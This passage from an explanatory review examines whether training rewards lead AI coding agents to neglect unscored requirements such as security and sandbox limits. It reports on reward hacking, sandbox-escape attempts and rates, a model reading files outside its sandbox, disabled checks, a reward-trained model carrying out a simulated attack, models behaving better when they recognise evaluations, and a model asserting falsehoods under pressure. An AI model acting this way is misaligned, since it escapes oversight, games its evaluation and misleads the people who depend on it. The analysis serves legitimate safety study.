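| Version with more tasks that reward restraint | 2.8 |

Rewarding restraint therefore seems to teach it. But the released version also improved on the starting point, so the experiment doesn't show that leaving restraint out of the reward made the model worse. It also tested for biased reasoning, not how often the model left the exercise.

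Rewards that favour exploits can do more harm than rewards that leave out a limit. Anthropic trained a version of Opus 4.8 on tasks that encouraged it to cheat, then put it in a simplified simulation of an attack on the company Hugging Face. That version carried out the attack in 38% of runs, and none of the eight production models ever did.

### How quickly a neglected limit can improve

When Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2 in November 2026, it reported fewer escapes from sandboxes (isolated environments for running programs) in controlled tests (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

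Anthropic's September assessment gives figures for earlier models, from coding tasks that a model can't complete without crossing the sandbox's boundary.

| Model | Runs with an attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0% |

Greater capability therefore does not always lead a model to neglect a requirement. Anthropic suspects that reward hacking was the main cause of these differences, and says it removed exploitable tasks from training and added tasks that reward restraint. This would fit the reward explanation well, but Anthropic changed many things between models and did not test each change separately.

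A low rate in one test doesn't guarantee good conduct elsewhere. In its safety findings on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reports that an outside partner saw the model exploit a flaw in a sandbox to read files outside it, although the model had never tried to leave its sandbox in Anthropic's own test. Anthropic rated the incident low severity. The September assessment also warns that more capable models may recognise evaluations and behave better during them, which would make test results a poorer guide to ordinary use.

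Serious misconduct appears to be rare in ordinary use. Anthropic's findings on Mythos 5.1 describe a group of incidents, some involving disabled checks, that made up fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. In these incidents, the model was trying to finish the user's task, not pursue an aim of its own. The 0.01% figure doesn't measure quieter neglect, such as missing documentation, which a monitor for dangerous actions isn't designed to flag.

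### Copied, unable or not told

Faults in an agent's work may have nothing to do with the reward. The agent may have copied human habits, lacked the necessary skill, or not been told what was needed.

Copying is a plausible explanation for the faults because they predate today's training methods. Kadam cites an early study in which GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that had learned mainly by imitating public code, wrote 1,689 programs for situations with a high risk of security faults. About 40% of them were vulnerable. Another study in Kadam's review tested Copilot in situations where human programmers had introduced a vulnerability. Copilot repeated the vulnerability more often than it wrote the corrected version, but not every time.

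Copying human examples can't easily explain the incidents, however, since few programmers would publish malicious software to win an exercise. Copying also doesn't predict that a model's behavior will change when developers change the reward but keep the human examples the same. Anthropic found such a change in its experiment with tasks that reward restraint.

If agents miss a requirement because they lack the skill to meet it, stating the requirement shouldn't help. The evidence on this differs between maintainability and security. When Kadam told models to write good-quality code and gave them one attempt, scanners found more maintainability issues in every model's code than without the instruction. Kadam also cites a review that measured a gap between models' knowledge of secure programming and their use of it in their own code. If that is right, giving a model specific security requirements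 should help more than asking for quality in general.

### What happened when agents received the requirements

*Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (Farinha, 2026) reports an October 2026 test of Claude Opus 4.7 as an agent on 59 short Python tasks. The agent did each task twice, once with the task alone and once with access to a tool that returned relevant security requirements from a manual. The tool received only the task description and a risk level, so the benchmark's tests could not influence which requirements it returned. The requirements included no code examples.

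| Measure | Task alone | With security requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks that passed all security tests | 26 (44.1%) | 46 (78.0%) |
| Individual security tests passed | 77.4% | 93.0% |
| Tasks that passed all functional tests | 25 (42.4%) | 20 (33.9%) |
| Tasks that passed every test of both kinds | 12 (20.3%) | 18 (30.5%) |

Of the 33 tasks that failed a security test the first time, 23 passed every security test when the agent had the requirements. Three other tasks passed the first time but failed a test when the agent had the requirements. So for most of the 33 tasks, the agent could write code that passed the security tests but had not done so unprompted. The gain in the last row could easily be due to chance (p = 0.109).

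A second experiment used 28 tasks from BaxBench. Among the working solutions, the share that resisted every attack rose from 65% to 86%, but the number of solutions that both worked and were secure rose only from 17 to 18.

Farinha examined why the functional results were disappointing. Of the 23 tasks that became secure, 17 failed at least one functional test. In seven of these, the agent had enforced a security requirement that the test contradicted. BaxBench has similar conflicts. One solution required passwords of at least eight characters, but the test used "pass1", and another would not start when given the benchmark's 11-character secret key.

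Training on such tests would be worse than leaving security out of the reward, because an agent would lose reward for enforcing a sensible password rule, and training would therefore discourage it. Farinha's benchmarks may not resemble any company's training tasks, but the audits found that many coding tests also enforce details nobody had asked for.

The agent also added protections that no test measured. In BaxBench, 16 of the 28 solutions written with the requirements limited a user's requests or resource use, while none of the ordinary solutions did. A text search can confirm that such a protection is present, but not that it works.

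The size of the effect is uncertain for several reasons. Farinha wrote the manual and judged the causes of the failures alone. The agent attempted each task only once per condition. A language model judged the results of the Python tests, and in two tasks it marked every security test as passed although the code had not run. The agent also received instructions for using the requirements, and Farinha didn't compare them with a simple request to write secure code, so the benefit may come partly from the reminder and not from the specific requirements. Hints may also help less in larger projects, where Zhao and colleagues found that hints about a vulnerability did not solve the problem.

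The larger gap in the evidence is that it doesn't show why the agent needed to be told. Farinha attributes many of the failures to poor specification, because nobody had told the agent what was required. Yet nobody told it to write readable variable names either, and a professional programmer would protect a login page without a reminder. An agent whose training never rewarded security might well leave it out unless asked, so the reward explanation also predicts that the agent would improve when told.

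Repeating the experiment on checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning would help distinguish the two explanations. The difference between the two conditions should grow during training if training on tests makes agents neglect unstated requirements, and stay about the same if agents have always depended on being told what is required.

### Where neglect could go next

Developers who accept these predictions will change their rewards, and the predictions may then turn out wrong. For example, agents should stop neglecting security, full disks and permission rules if graders cover them. The more general claim that agents neglect whatever remains unscored can be proved wrong only if someone lists the unscored requirements in advance.

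The effort-budget model used earlier gives a reason to expect that rewarding one neglected quality will worsen the neglect of others. Suppose that work has four equally valuable qualities: function, speed, security and documentation, with the same square roots and effective weights as before (1 if rewarded, 0.2 if not). When the reward covers function and speed, documentation receives 0.04 / 2.08 of the effort, or 1.9%. Adding security to the reward lowers this to 0.04 / 3.04, or 1.3%, so documentation loses almost a third of its share even though its own weight is unchanged.

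This assumes that effort spent on one quality doesn't help another. In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026), Liang, Gan and colleagues present evidence that it sometimes does. They showed models some functional and security tests before the models wrote any code, and kept hidden other tests that covered different forms of attack or different behaviour. Showing the first set raised the share of programs that passed all the hidden tests by 19.3 percentage points on average. If the models had met the visible requirements by neglecting the hidden ones, this share should have fallen. It did fall in two of the nine combinations of model and benchmark.

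Even so, some programs that passed every visible test still failed hidden ones. Liang and colleagues also let models revise their code after a failed test. On one benchmark, only 21 of 110 first attempts failed a visible test and were revised, and only four of these revisions turned a failure on the hidden tests into a success. The other 89 attempts weren't revised, so any vulnerability to the hidden attacks remained. The experiment changed what the models saw, not how they were trained, so it can't show whether thousands of rewarded episodes would shift effort away from hidden requirements.

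When a stand-in for a requirement is scored, neglect may also shift to the parts of the requirement that the stand-in doesn't measure. Kadam compared published techniques for improving AI-written code and found that security techniques reduced warnings from automatic detectors far more often than they increased the share of programs that were both working and secure.

Comparing successive models gives only hints about whether improving on one requirement worsens another. In Anthropic's test, Mythos 5.1 was much better than Mythos 5 at staying inside its sandbox. It was also less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, and more often followed instructions to assert things it knew to be false. Anthropic's findings don't connect the two changes, and a company that trains for many requirements at once will see performance on some of them worsen by chance.
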